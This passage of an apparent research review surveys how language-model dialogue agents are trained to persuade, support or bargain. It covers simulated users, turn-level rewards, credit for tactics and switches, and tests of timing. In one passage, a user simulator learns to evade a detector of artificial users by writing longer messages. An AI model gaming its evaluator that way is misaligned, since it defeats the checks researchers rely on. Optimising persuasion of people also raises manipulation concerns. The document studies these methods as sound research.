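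After each message, a classifier decides what the message actually did, whatever tactic label the system gave it. It may have tried to influence the user, asked for information, or made social contact. Only attempts at influence can change beliefs, desires and intentions. For these, the simulator rates the message's relevance, the quality of its argument and the strength of its superficial cues (such as the speaker's credentials) as low, medium or high, or 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. It then computes two scores:

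central = η × relevance × argument quality

peripheral = (1 − η) × cue strength

The parameter η is the user's tendency to think things through. With η = 0.6, high relevance, and medium argument quality and cues, the central score (0.24) is higher than the other score (0.20), so the user weighs the argument instead of relying on the cues. The user then accepts the message, stays noncommittal or rejects it, depending on how far the message is from their own position.

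After each message, a language model proposes changes to the simulated user's beliefs, desires and intentions, and fixed rules limit their size. If the user thinks the message through and accepts it, a belief can move by at most 1.0, a desire by 0.5 and an intention by 0.8. If the user is noncommittal, the limits are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Raising an intention to donate from 1 to 3 therefore takes at least three accepted messages, or seven that leave the user noncommittal. The limits prevent the sudden conversions seen in some simpler simulators.

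They also build in assumptions about timing. In Cog-Sim, a question can't directly raise a user's willingness, but it can change the user's mood, bring out information and alter how the language model interprets later messages. The benefit of listening depends on how strong those indirect effects are. Pressure raises the user's arousal, but the published rules don't track how often the system has repeated itself. A moderately good argument can therefore keep raising an intention each turn unless the language model takes the repetition into account.

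To test Cog-Sim, Ma and colleagues saved 100 starting points per task and sent messages at four levels of strength to the simulated user, with two wordings of each. In bargaining, the four levels were a question without an offer, an offer of 95% of the seller's latest price, an offer of 98% to 99%, and the full price with immediate payment. A language model scored the user's change or concession from 0 to 3. From the weakest level to the strongest, the average score rose from 0.60 to 1.55 in emotional support, from 1.12 to 1.87 in donation persuasion and from 0.23 to 2.01 in bargaining, and it never fell from one level to the next.

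Simulators that relied on prompts alone changed less in the first two tasks. In bargaining, they reacted mainly to the full price, while Cog-Sim also responded to the offers in between. The test is good evidence that a stronger message gets a stronger reaction, but it covers only single messages and has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether the third argument in a row should work less well than the first. Ma and colleagues leave calibration against human data to future work.

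Cog-Sim's most useful feature for learning about tactic switches is the checkpoint it saves before each move, which includes the user's complete state and the random number generator. Training can return to that checkpoint, keep the tactic in one continuation and replace it in another. This meets the coverage condition by design, at least for the simulated population.

### Rules about pressure and repetition

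*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes PersuArena, which has explicit rules about staying with a tactic too long. Each simulated user has a hidden type of resistance. Some hold a firm belief, some feel that their identity is under threat, some dislike pressure itself, and some have conflicting motives. The system isn't given the user's type and has to infer it from the conversation.

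In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer must persuade Marcus Webb, the head of critical care, to give up a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. Her strongest argument is that the hospital's accreditation depends on the change. But any hint of an administrative motive makes Webb more resistant, so she should first find out what worries him.

Two rules directly concern timing. Under the first, pushy language and repeated arguments raise the simulated user's resistance, and enough pressure can undo earlier progress. Under the second, the user becomes permanently immune to a tactic that is repeated more than twice without measurable progress. Liu and colleagues adapted both rules from psychological research on resistance to persuasion, but say they chose specific details, such as the threshold of two, themselves. The rules are written instructions that the language model playing the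 user has to apply to the conversation it reads, with no program to count the repetitions.

This makes the training circular. Suppose that facts win a donation on 30% of attempts and a story on 20%, and that a simulator makes users immune to facts after two failed attempts. A good learner will switch to the story on the third attempt. If real people are still persuaded by facts 25% of the time on the third attempt, the switch is a mistake, and nothing in the simulator can reveal it. A simulator that ignores repetition has the opposite problem. Facts then work 30% of the time on every attempt, so the best policy is to present facts until the conversation ends. (In practice, a language model without an explicit rule will have some reaction to repetition left over from its original training, so the policy learns to suit that instead.)

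PersuArena uses the same idea in two more places. The persuading system is instructed to try a different angle within one or two turns when the user dismisses an argument, and the model that judges its performance gives credit for doing so. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that test results partly measure how well a system follows this advice. A trained system that changes tactics promptly after resistance has learned to do what its designers advised, and only tests with people can show whether that advice is right.

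A uniform threshold also lets a system avoid triggering the immunity rule by changing tactics every two turns, whatever the user writes. A designer can make such schedules less effective by giving each simulated user a different tolerance for repetition, such as one to five attempts, and having the user's replies show when that tolerance is running out. The system then benefits from reading the replies, but the range of tolerances still has to come from human data.

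Using several language models to play the user is a partial check on the simulator. Liu and colleagues tested one trained persuader against three such models, and it persuaded 12.5%, 62.5% and 50% of the simulated users who were torn between motives. The number of scenarios was small, but the results suggest that the same written profile can lead to quite different behavior depending on which model plays the user. All three models followed the same rules, so even a persuader that succeeds with all of them has not been tested on users with a different tolerance for repetition.

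### How closely simulated users match people

Language models that play users are too easy to deal with. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one fixed agent on τ-bench, a benchmark of service requests such as returning an item. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses records from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an automated sales agent had held 2,790 conversations with real customers, 793 of whom had paid. At several points in these conversations, Chen had a language model write the customer's next message, then compared it with the real one by having another model label both on a scale from resisting to deciding.

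| Comparison | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate on service requests (Phan and colleagues) | 63.6% | 82.4–84.4% |
| Messages showing resistance, customers who never paid (Chen) | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Messages weighing the purchase, customers who never paid (Chen) | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Customers weighing the purchase after a sales pitch (Chen) | 45% | 75% |

The last row matters most for timing. When a pitch comes too early, a real customer often says "I'm busy" or "not now", and a system needs such replies to learn to wait. A simulated customer asks about the price instead, so a system that practises with it will learn that pitching early does little harm.

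Chen also told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This cut the average error to a fifth, but the simulator still resisted too little where the customer never paid and now resisted too much where the customer did. Chen's conclusion that better prompts can't solve the problem is probably too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show part of this gap. Suppose half of all customers say "I'm busy" at some point and never pay, while the other half ask about the price and half of those pay. A perfect simulator, which can't know who will pay, says "I'm busy" half the time. But two thirds of the real customers who never paid said it, and none of those who paid did. The simulator would therefore seem to resist too little in the first group and too much in the second. The comparison after a sales pitch avoids this problem because it doesn't sort customers by what they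 did later.

Simulated users also respond to different tactics than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models with users of an online forum where people confirm whether a reply changed their view. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this finding. Among 32 people who debated a language model, those who heard more appeals to authority moved less towards its position, although the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). A planner that trains with an ordinary language model may therefore learn to cite credentials when an emotional appeal would work better on a person.

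Moore and colleagues also asked people to report their belief after every message, the kind of record needed to study timing. About half barely changed their belief. The others changed a lot early on, then went part of the way back. A judge model rated the human-likeness of real belief changes at 80 out of 100, those of an ordinary language model at 65, and those of a simulator that updates a small network of linked beliefs at 81. As with Cog-Sim, the explicit structure seems to help, though the rating comes from another language model. The choice of simulator also changed which persuading systems ranked highest.

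Several teams have trained models specifically to play users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that more capable models were not necessarily more faithful, so using a stronger general model is not a reliable alternative. Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations, some of which include people's own notes on why they wrote each message. They then rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits of real users, such as gradually shifting the goal or leaving a question unanswered. Part of the reward depends on whether the habit appears at a fitting point in the conversation. On a benchmark of behaviour over whole conversations, MIMESIS scored 94.0 for fidelity, and the best general model scored 80.6.

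Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator for messages that a judge can't tell from the real user's. The judge sees both messages and gives a score s from 1 (the real one is clearly human) to 7 (the simulated one is). The reward is:

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The simulator gets no extra reward for scores above 5, because in early trials it learned to seem more human than real people. When people had to pick the real user's message, they chose the simulated one 57% of the time in chats and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions, where 50% means they could not tell the two apart. This is a strong result for single replies, but it does not show that the simulated user would lose patience at the right moment.

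Longer conversations are harder to simulate. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulator against a fixed detector of artificial users. Within 75 training steps, the simulator was evading detection by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. A planner that practised with it would have learned when to change tactics from this unnatural pattern. The researchers therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps. In conversations of at most five user messages, their final model both covered the user's task and passed as natural 46% of the time, compared with 14% for the best earlier simulator.

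Better simulators appear to produce better systems. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training with a role-playing language model brought no gain: people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. When the simulator had been trained on real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. Agents trained with MIMESIS also scored higher than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested on nine unfamiliar simulators, averaging 29.5 against 26.1, but no people took part in that test.

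No single simulator covers the full range of real user behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examined 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they miss some common patterns and produce others that real users don't show. Combining two simulators with different gaps helped somewhat. A designer interested in timing can also combine simulators, but should check how the combined set of simulated users responds to a change of tactic. This check requires a modest number of human conversations in which the system uses one tactic for two turns, then randomly either keeps it or switches. Suppose switching raises the share of people who reply with a question from 20% to 35%, but raises the share of simulated users who do so only from 40% to 42%. A planner trained on those simulated users will learn that switching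 has little effect, even if each simulated reply reads as if a person wrote it.

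## Rewarding the tactic, the wording and the moment of change

Suppose a volunteer bluntly asks a stranger for a donation at turn four, and the stranger says no. Asking may have been the wrong tactic for this person, the wording may have been too blunt, or the request may have come too early. If the only reward is a 0 at the end of the conversation, it fits all three explanations equally well.

### One number for three mistakes

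More conversations help only if the system varies its tactics, wording and timing independently. Take a request whose chance of success depends on how and when the volunteer makes it:

| | Blunt request | Gentle request |
|---|---|---|
| Turn four | 20% | 40% |
| Turn seven | 40% | 60% |

In a hypothetical example, a system that is always blunt at turn four and always gentle at turn seven succeeds 20% of the time at turn four and 60% at turn seven. Wording and timing each account for half of the difference, but the results would look the same if wording accounted for all of it. More conversations of these two kinds wouldn't separate the two effects. A trained policy can easily develop this kind of fixed pairing when one network chooses both the tactic and the words.

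Even a system that tries all four combinations needs many examples of each. It needs about 80 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 20% and 40% at the usual significance threshold. For rates of 50% and 55%, it needs about 1,600 of each. These figures are for a single decision, and a ten-turn conversation contains ten decisions.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, shows how coarse the resulting credit is. It holds several conversations from the same starting point and compares their returns:

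A = (G − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one conversation in a group of four succeeds, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Every turn in a conversation gets that conversation's advantage. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues found that such uninformative groups became more common as they trained a persuader on final rewards alone.

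A designer can respond by adding rewards during the conversation, or by working out more carefully which decisions produced the final one.

### Rewards at every turn

Simulated users make the first approach cheap, because a program can report the user's state after every message. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, use this to train models in four kinds of scene: comforting someone in distress, holding a boundary under pressure, repairing trust after a mistake and building rapport. Their simulator tracks the user's negative emotion and the state of the relationship, each from 0 to 100. The reward for a turn is:

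r = ½ · (fall in negative emotion) / 100 + ½ · (rise in relationship) / 100

A reply that lowers negative emotion from 75 to 65 and raises the relationship from 20 to 26 earns 0.08. Zhu and colleagues then subtract the conversation's average turn reward r̄, multiply the difference by 15 and add it to the GRPO advantage for the final outcome:

A(turn) = A(outcome) + 15 · (r − r̄)

If a conversation has an outcome advantage of +0.5 and turn rewards of 0.08, −0.02 and 0.03, the three turns get credits of +1.25, −0.25 and +0.50. Training now discourages the second reply even though the conversation went well. The corrections to the outcome advantage (+0.75, −0.75 and 0) add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the conversation's average credit.

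Training raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means that the user ended up no better or worse off. The model reached only −4.9 without turn rewards and +10.0 without the subtraction. Scores improved as the multiplier on turn rewards rose to between 10 and 15, but fell at 20. When tested with a second simulator that was not used in training, the model improved from −23.7 to +16.6. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned one simulator's quirks, though both simulators are language models.

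A turn reward shows where a conversation improved or got worse, but not whether the tactic, the wording or the moment was responsible. A turn that affected the user may also have worked because of an earlier one. For example, a good question often has no effect until the volunteer uses the answer.

Liu and colleagues deal with this delay differently. After each reply in PersuArena, their simulated persuasion setting, they copy the conversation and ask the model playing the user three yes/no questions. These cover whether the persuader has understood the user's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the user feels more open than before. The model's probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no", averaged over the questions, gives a belief B between −1 and 1. The persuader never sees the questions or the answers. The reward for turn t is:

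r = (B(t) − B(t−1)) / 2

Rewarding the level of belief would give the persuader credit for a user who was receptive from the start. Rewarding the change in belief avoids that. The rewards over a whole conversation add up to half the difference between the last belief and the first, so a persuader can't get extra reward by prolonging the conversation or by repeatedly lowering and raising the user's belief.

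Each turn also gets credit for all later changes. The table compares this rule with Zhu and colleagues' rule in an invented conversation with turn rewards of 0, 0.3 and 0.3. Both rules subtract the average reward, 0.2, from each reward. Liu and colleagues use the average over a group of conversations, which is assumed here to be 0.2 as well.

| Turn | Reward | Credit from this turn only | Credit from this turn onward |
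|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Argument | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Second argument | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The narrower rule discourages the question even if the question made the arguments possible. The broader rule doesn't, but it wouldn't discourage a pointless remark in the same place either. Neither rule can be used to determine what would have happened without the question.

PersuArena also gives a final reward of 3 points for acceptance, 1 for acceptance subject to checking one fact, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the persuader's approach. Liu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with different combinations of rewards and tested each version on 120 new scenarios.

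| Training reward | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Decision only | 24.2% |
| Decision and judge's score | 35.8% |
| Belief changes only | 19.2% |
| Decision, judge's score and belief changes | 52.5% |

The third row is the most informative about timing. That persuader won conditional acceptance in another 37.5% of scenarios, so it made users more receptive. But its reward gave little incentive to move from winning people over to getting a firm answer. Doubling the weight on belief changes in the full version had a similar effect. Users' final belief was as high as under the best version, but full acceptance fell to 30.0%. Adding turn rewards can therefore teach a system to stay too long with whatever makes the user feel better. Liu and colleagues trained each weighting only once and tested only on simulated listeners, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

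### Penalising a change of mind

A request made too early can also produce a hollow yes. The stranger agrees in order to end the pressure and then gives nothing. A reward for agreement treats this as a success, which favours asking early. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, add a penalty for such reversals to a donation task:

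r = 0.4 · agreement + 0.4 · donation − 0.2 · change of mind

(The printed formula has "change" in place of the agreement term, but the text makes the meaning clear.) If every term ran from 0 to 1, the reward would be 0.8 for a stranger who agreed and made the largest donation, 0.2 for one who agreed and then backed out, and 0 for one who politely declined throughout. These weights would still reward an insincere agreement more than an honest refusal, so a designer who wants to discourage insincere agreement altogether would need a penalty larger than the reward for agreement.

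When Zeng and colleagues describe their data, they group people who agreed to donate but didn't with people who donated without having agreed. If the penalty uses the same definition, it also discourages the system from winning over someone who first said no.

Zeng and colleagues report fewer changes of mind and slightly higher donations with the penalty, but the evidence is weak. The system learned from three small networks that predict agreement, donation and change of mind from the dialogue. These networks explain 1.5%, 15.5% and 6.3% of the variation in the real outcomes, respectively. The researchers also measured the trained system's success with predicted rewards, without asking people. Checking whether an agreement lasts is still useful, but a record of who actually donated would be a better check than a prediction.

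### Trying alternatives from the same point

The most direct way to find out what a question contributed is to return to that point in the conversation and try another tactic. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a search tree. From a given point, the search tries different support tactics and follows each continuation for up to three further turns, with language models writing both sides. A judge model scores every supporter reply for empathy, information, naturalness and strategic effect. A tactic's value is the average score of the replies that come after it, so a question gets credit for the better replies it makes possible. The search passes these values back to the earlier tactics on the same branch.

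The training step then ties the values to the policy's probabilities. Each point in the tree has a "flow", which combines its search value with a learned value. Along any stretch of the tree, the policy's probabilities should satisfy:

flow at the end = flow at the start × product of the tactic probabilities

If the flow is 0.8 at the start and 0.2 two tactics later, the probabilities of those two tactics should multiply to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Raising the value of the end point raises the probabilities of both tactics that led there. A ten-turn conversation contains 55 stretches of one or more consecutive turns, and each supplies a constraint like this one.

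On the ESConv support conversations, the trained system matched the human supporter's tactic 65.1% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the next best system. This measures agreement with the supporters, who may have chosen some tactics at a poor moment. Because the judge scores every reply, the results also don't show how well training would work with a final reward alone.

CSTPO (cognitive-state transition-driven policy optimization), the method Ma and colleagues use to train their model, does start from the final reward alone. It uses three expected returns. V(x) is the expected return in situation x before the system has chosen anything. U(x, k) is the expected return once it has chosen tactic k but not yet written a message. Q(x, k, u) is the expected return once it has also written message u. The advantage of the whole move then splits into two parts:

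Q − V = (U − V) + (Q − U)

The first part belongs to the tactic and the second to the wording. Suppose V is 0.42, choosing to present facts raises the expected return to 0.50, and the actual message lowers it to 0.46. The tactic gets +0.08 and the wording gets −0.04. A method that used only the total of +0.04 would make both the tactic and the clumsy message more likely.

The wording credit averages to zero for each tactic, because U is the mean of Q over the messages that the policy might write under that tactic. If the policy is equally likely to write a message worth 0.46 or one worth 0.54, U is 0.50 and the wording credits are −0.04 and +0.04. Good or bad phrasing therefore can't make a tactic look better or worse in the long run. The model writes a tactic label before each message, so training can apply the tactic credit to the label and the wording credit to the message.

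V, U and Q are unknown in practice, so a separate network estimates V and U from the conversation, the hidden state of Cog-Sim, the simulated user, and the number of turns left. In place of Q, the method uses observed outcomes. At a few points in each conversation, training restores a saved checkpoint of Cog-Sim and plays out four continuations, covering two tactics with two wordings each. The original conversation is one of the four, so only three are new. The method picks these points before the conversation's outcome is known, so it can't select the interesting ones afterwards.

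Suppose the original message presents facts and leads to a donation, while a second message that also presents facts does not. The average for facts is 0.5, so the tactic's credit is 0.5 − 0.42 = +0.08. The original wording's credit is 1 − 0.50 = +0.50. Two other continuations that tell a story help the network estimate U for stories, but they do not enter either credit. The model never learns directly from the extra conversations. The method thus collects results for the two tactics side by side but does not subtract one from the other.

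Most turns have no extra continuations, because Ma and colleagues branch at only two points per conversation in the donation and bargaining tasks and four in emotional support, while a conversation can last thirty turns. At the other turns, the method takes the same final return and subtracts V to credit the tactic and U to credit the wording. In the example, the tactic and the wording would receive +0.58 and +0.50 after a success, and −0.42 and −0.50 after a failure. Each outcome therefore reinforces or discourages both by nearly the same amount, and the difference of 0.08 emerges only in the average over many conversations.

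Ma and colleagues tested the method on 100 cases per task, using a model with 14 billion parameters. The figures are average returns, from 0 to 1. The third column gives the results when one shared value estimate replaces V and U.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | CSTPO | One shared value estimate | Best GPT-5.5 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.582 | 0.624 | 0.549 | 0.632 |
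| Donation | 0.420 | 0.460 | 0.380 | 0.450 |
| Bargaining | 0.440 | 0.491 | 0.389 | 0.489 |

In emotional support, nearly all the improvement came from more workable plans, while the user's mood improved about as much as before. In bargaining, the improvement came mainly from better prices. CSTPO also improved on its starting point in all three tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. Five people compared CSTPO's conversations with those of three GPT-5.5 systems. Of 27 comparisons on qualities such as persuasiveness and naturalness, 13 clearly favoured CSTPO and three clearly favoured a rival.

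With the shared value estimate, reinforcement learning made the model worse on every task. This is good evidence that assigning credit separately matters in this setup, but it may overstate the general advantage, since ordinary reinforcement learning with a single value estimate has improved many other dialogue systems. The shared version may have needed different settings.

### Credit for the switch itself

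CSTPO gives credit to the tactic that the system chose. It has no separate credit for keeping the previous tactic or replacing it, although one could calculate it from the same estimates. Say the volunteer has been listening, continues to listen with a probability of 0.7, and has an expected return of 0.39 by doing so. Since the overall value of 0.42 is an average over all choices, the average value of switching to something else must be:

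(0.42 − 0.7 × 0.39) / 0.3 = 0.49

Switching is therefore worth 0.10 more than continuing.

Credit for the switch lets a learner with limited data pool its evidence, though a learner with unlimited data wouldn't need it. With eight tactics, a volunteer who should stop listening can move to any of seven others. Tactic credit divides the examples among those seven, leaving few for each. Credit for the switch combines them, so the learner can use them all to learn when to stop listening.

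HiPER, the system by Peng and colleagues that writes KEEP or SWITCH at every turn, has such a credit. As Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues set it out, the formula is:

A(switch decision) = (y − β) · (V_H − V_L)

Here y is 1 if the system switched and 0 if it kept its subgoal, and β is the probability that it would switch. V_H is the expected return from choosing a new subgoal, and V_L is the expected return from continuing the old one. In the volunteer's case, β is 0.3 and the gain from switching, V_H − V_L, is 0.10. A switch gets 0.7 × 0.10 = +0.07, and a keep gets −0.3 × 0.10 = −0.03. Subtracting the overall value of 0.42 from V_H (0.49) and V_L (0.39) gives the same numbers, so the formula is the ordinary advantage applied to a choice between two options.

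The rarer decision gets the larger credit. If the system would switch only 5% of the time, the same gain gives a switch a credit of +0.095 and a keep a credit of −0.005. This lets a system learn quickly from an unusual switch that it predicts will help.

HiPER also assigns separate credit to the subgoal and the action. A subgoal gets credit for the rewards that arrive while it is active, plus the estimated value of the state in which the next subgoal begins. An action gets credit for the rewards that follow it within the same segment, plus the value of the state at the end of that segment. In a conversation, HiPER's three credits would correspond to the moment of change, the tactic and the wording, so of these methods it comes closest to fully solving the volunteer's problem.

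The weak point is the comparison between V_H and V_L. Training fits V_H only on turns where the system chose a new subgoal, and V_L only for subgoals it pursued, so at every turn one of the two values is extrapolated from other situations. If V_H is 0.05 too low and V_L is 0.06 too high, a true gain of 0.10 from switching looks like a loss of 0.01, and training discourages the switch.

HiPER then rescales the credits in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. When all the gains in a batch are small, this can turn estimation errors into strong signals. Zhu and colleagues had a related problem with final rewards and set a minimum on the standard deviation in their formula. Without that minimum, their model scored +14.4 instead of +22.4.

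### Penalties for switching too soon or too late

Even with separate credit, HiPER often replaced a subgoal after a single turn. It did so on more than half of all turns in the household and shopping tests by Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues. A subgoal such as "heat the food" takes several actions, so subgoals are of little use to a system that changes them at every step.

By the end of one run on household tasks, only 1.6% of the system's outputs contained a valid keep-or-switch decision, yet it still completed 81% of its tasks. The success rate did not reveal this problem, so anyone who wants to know how a system decides to switch has to record its decisions as well.

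Their remedy, STAC (stable temporal abstraction via constrained optimization), subtracts two penalties from the rescaled switch credit:

- 0.1 for switching when the current subgoal is only one turn old
- 0.1 for keeping a subgoal that is at least eight turns old

A credit of +0.07 for abandoning a one-turn-old subgoal becomes −0.03, so training now discourages the switch. A credit of +0.50 becomes +0.40, so training still encourages it. The penalties therefore reverse the direction of training only when the original credit is small. They change the credit for the keep-or-switch decision, but not the task reward, the value estimates or the credits for subgoals and actions. The deliberation cost, by contrast, applies to every switch and enters the reward.

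| | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Success, household tasks | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Success, shopping tasks | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Turns with a switch after one turn, household / shopping | 55% / 60% | 7% / 15% |
| Turns with a subgoal kept too long, household / shopping | 15% / 11% | 10% / 4% |

The average household subgoal lasted 4.0 turns instead of 1.7, and the average shopping subgoal under STAC lasted 2.9. Still, 27% of household subgoals and 36% of shopping subgoals lasted only a single turn. The biggest improvement came in chores that require fetching two objects one after the other, where success rose from 23% to 81%. HiPER's results there varied very widely between runs, but sticking to one aim should help most in this kind of task. With a second small model, success rose from 28.6% to 52.1% on household tasks and from 1.8% to 17.6% on shopping.

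Most of the improvement came from the penalty for switching subgoals too soon. Used alone, it raised success on household tasks to 89.2%, while the penalty for keeping a subgoal too long left it at 84.1%, close to HiPER's result. But with only the first penalty, the system kept old subgoals too long on 18.5% of turns. The second penalty seems to counteract this, although three training runs per version are too few to show that it also improves success.

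Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues also varied the size of both penalties together on the household tasks.

| Penalty | Success | Turns with a switch after one turn | Turns with a subgoal kept too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3% | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| 0.025 | 87.2% | 31.8% | 13.2% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 17.6% | 11.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.4% | 7.3% | 9.8% |
| 0.2 | 90.9% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| 0.4 | 87.5% | 2.2% | 5.4% |

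Both kinds of supposed mistake become steadily rarer as the penalty grows, but the success rate peaks at a penalty of 0.1 and then falls. This is probably because some of the switches after one turn were correct, and a heavy penalty suppresses them along with the others. The drop from 91.4% to 87.5% is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, so this explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers also chose 0.1 because it did best in this comparison, so the peak is probably slightly overstated.

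STAC produced longer segments and higher success, but this doesn't show that each switch came at the right moment. The penalties depend only on how many turns have passed. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a simple ban on switching after a single turn. If such a ban worked as well, the improvement would come from a rule about the number of turns, not from a better reading of the situation. They also did not vary the two limits, and each comparison rests on three training runs. The advantage on household tasks is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

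Limits chosen for chores and shopping may not suit a conversation, where a one-turn tactic is often right. A stranger who asks "So how do I give?" after a single question should get an answer, and a penalty of 0.1 discourages giving one. The upper limit would also need to change. The researchers divided 50 available turns by an average of 5.6 subgoals per household task, which gives about nine turns each, and rounded down to eight. The same calculation for a ten-turn appeal with three phases gives a limit of about three, and a limit of eight would hardly ever apply.

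### Detecting success, setting a timer or predicting the duration

A system can also follow a stopping rule that it has not learned from rewards. Robotics offers a cleaner comparison of such rules than dialogue research does. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms. A language model issued a command, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and a second model moved the arm. They varied only the rule for when control returned to the language model for a new command. Under the first rule, a detector checked whether the arm had carried out the command. Under the second, control returned every eight seconds. Under the third, the language model predicted how long each command would take.

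| Stopping rule | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting success | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Fixed timer | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Predicted duration | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |

Each figure averages 1,000 trials. The rule made little difference on short tasks, which need almost no sequencing of commands. On long tasks, checking for success beat predicting the duration by 14 percentage points. Hu and colleagues suggest that prediction did badly because the arm's movements vary too much to predict how long they will take. A volunteer who decides at turn one to listen for exactly three turns faces the same difficulty, since strangers open up at different speeds.

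The fixed timer did better than prediction on long tasks, though it used no information about the situation. A dialogue system that plans how long each phase will last may also do worse than a good fixed schedule, even though its plans look more sophisticated.

The detector could read the simulator's internal state, including which objects were touching, and no dialogue system will have that kind of access to real people. Hu and colleagues therefore corrupted its answers at random. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false reports of success reduced performance sharply, because the first model moved on to the next command before the arm had finished. Missed successes did less damage, but only because the errors were independent and the next check was usually right, whereas a real detector tends to repeat its mistakes.

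In a conversation, the equivalent of a detector is a check on whether the tactic has achieved its purpose, such as making the stranger want to help. If the system mistakes a polite "sounds great" for real interest, it wrongly concludes that the tactic has worked and makes its request too early. If it misses a sign of interest, the harm depends on whether the stranger gives another.

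## Testing whether a trained policy has learned timing

A policy has learned timing if it switches tactics in response to the user's behaviour and doing so gives a higher return than the best fixed schedule. A success rate alone doesn't show that either condition holds. Six steps can test both with simulated users, starting with the one that takes the least work, and a trial with people should follow.

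### Step 1: log the switches

The first step is to record the tactic at every turn alongside the outcome. Suppose a volunteer asks questions for three turns, gives facts for two, tells a story for four and makes a request on the tenth. The tactic could have changed at nine points and changed at three, so the switch rate is 33%. The segments last three, two, four and one turns. The last segment is that short because the conversation ended, so it shouldn't count as a tactic dropped too soon.

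Average segment lengths can mislead. Under STAC, the method that penalises switching too soon or too late, the average household subgoal lasted 4.0 turns, but half lasted about three turns or less and one in ten lasted more than eight. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole distribution, together with the switch rate and the share of outputs that contain a readable keep-or-switch decision. They exclude unreadable decisions from the segment statistics, so when most outputs are unreadable, as in one HiPER run, those statistics describe very little of the system's behaviour.

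Conversation logs can show that a policy hasn't learned timing. If it switches tactics at the same turn in every conversation, it is following a fixed schedule, however often it succeeds. But varied switch turns don't prove that a policy responds to the user, because random switching produces them too.

### Step 2: compare with rules that ignore the user

The trained policy should then be compared with three baselines: random choice, the best single tactic and the best fixed schedule. A policy that beats random choice has learned something about which tactics work. If it also beats the best single tactic, using one tactic for everyone isn't enough. Only beating the best fixed schedule shows that responding to the user helps, and even then the benefit may come from choosing the right tactic for each person rather than from changing tactics at the right time.

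Simple rules can be hard to beat. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that carries out tasks on a simulated phone. At each turn, a trained controller decides whether the agent should ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The study scored 18 ways of making this choice on a measure that combines success, cost and serious errors. Fifteen of them did worse than always taking the same kind of action, whichever one scored best overall. The trained controller beat that rule by 0.009, while perfect choices would have beaten it by 0.111.

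To find the best fixed schedule, a tester can start with simple ones. With ten tactics and ten turns, about 30,000 sequences have two switches or fewer. The tester can try each a few times, drop the worse half and repeat. The winner then needs to be retested on new users, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 1,000 schedules all succeed half the time and each gets 100 conversations, the luckiest will score about 66%. Without the retest, that schedule would look better than a policy that succeeds 60% of the time.

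The tester should also compare the policy and the schedule directly. Liu and colleagues tested their controller against a schedule that overrode the agent about as often, but always with the same kind of action. The controller raised the task score by 0.028, with an uncertainty interval that excluded zero, while the schedule raised it by 0.008, with an interval that included zero. The difference between the two was 0.020, but its interval ran from −0.004 to 0.044 and so included zero. A repeat found a difference of 0.014, again with an interval that included zero. It therefore remains unclear whether the controller's choices raise the score more than the schedule does.

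### Step 3: shuffle the timing

To shuffle the timing, the tester runs the policy with many users and notes when it switches tactics. The tester then runs new conversations with the same users, but makes the policy switch at a time recorded from a different user's conversation. Early and late switches remain as common as before, but the timing no longer depends on the user.

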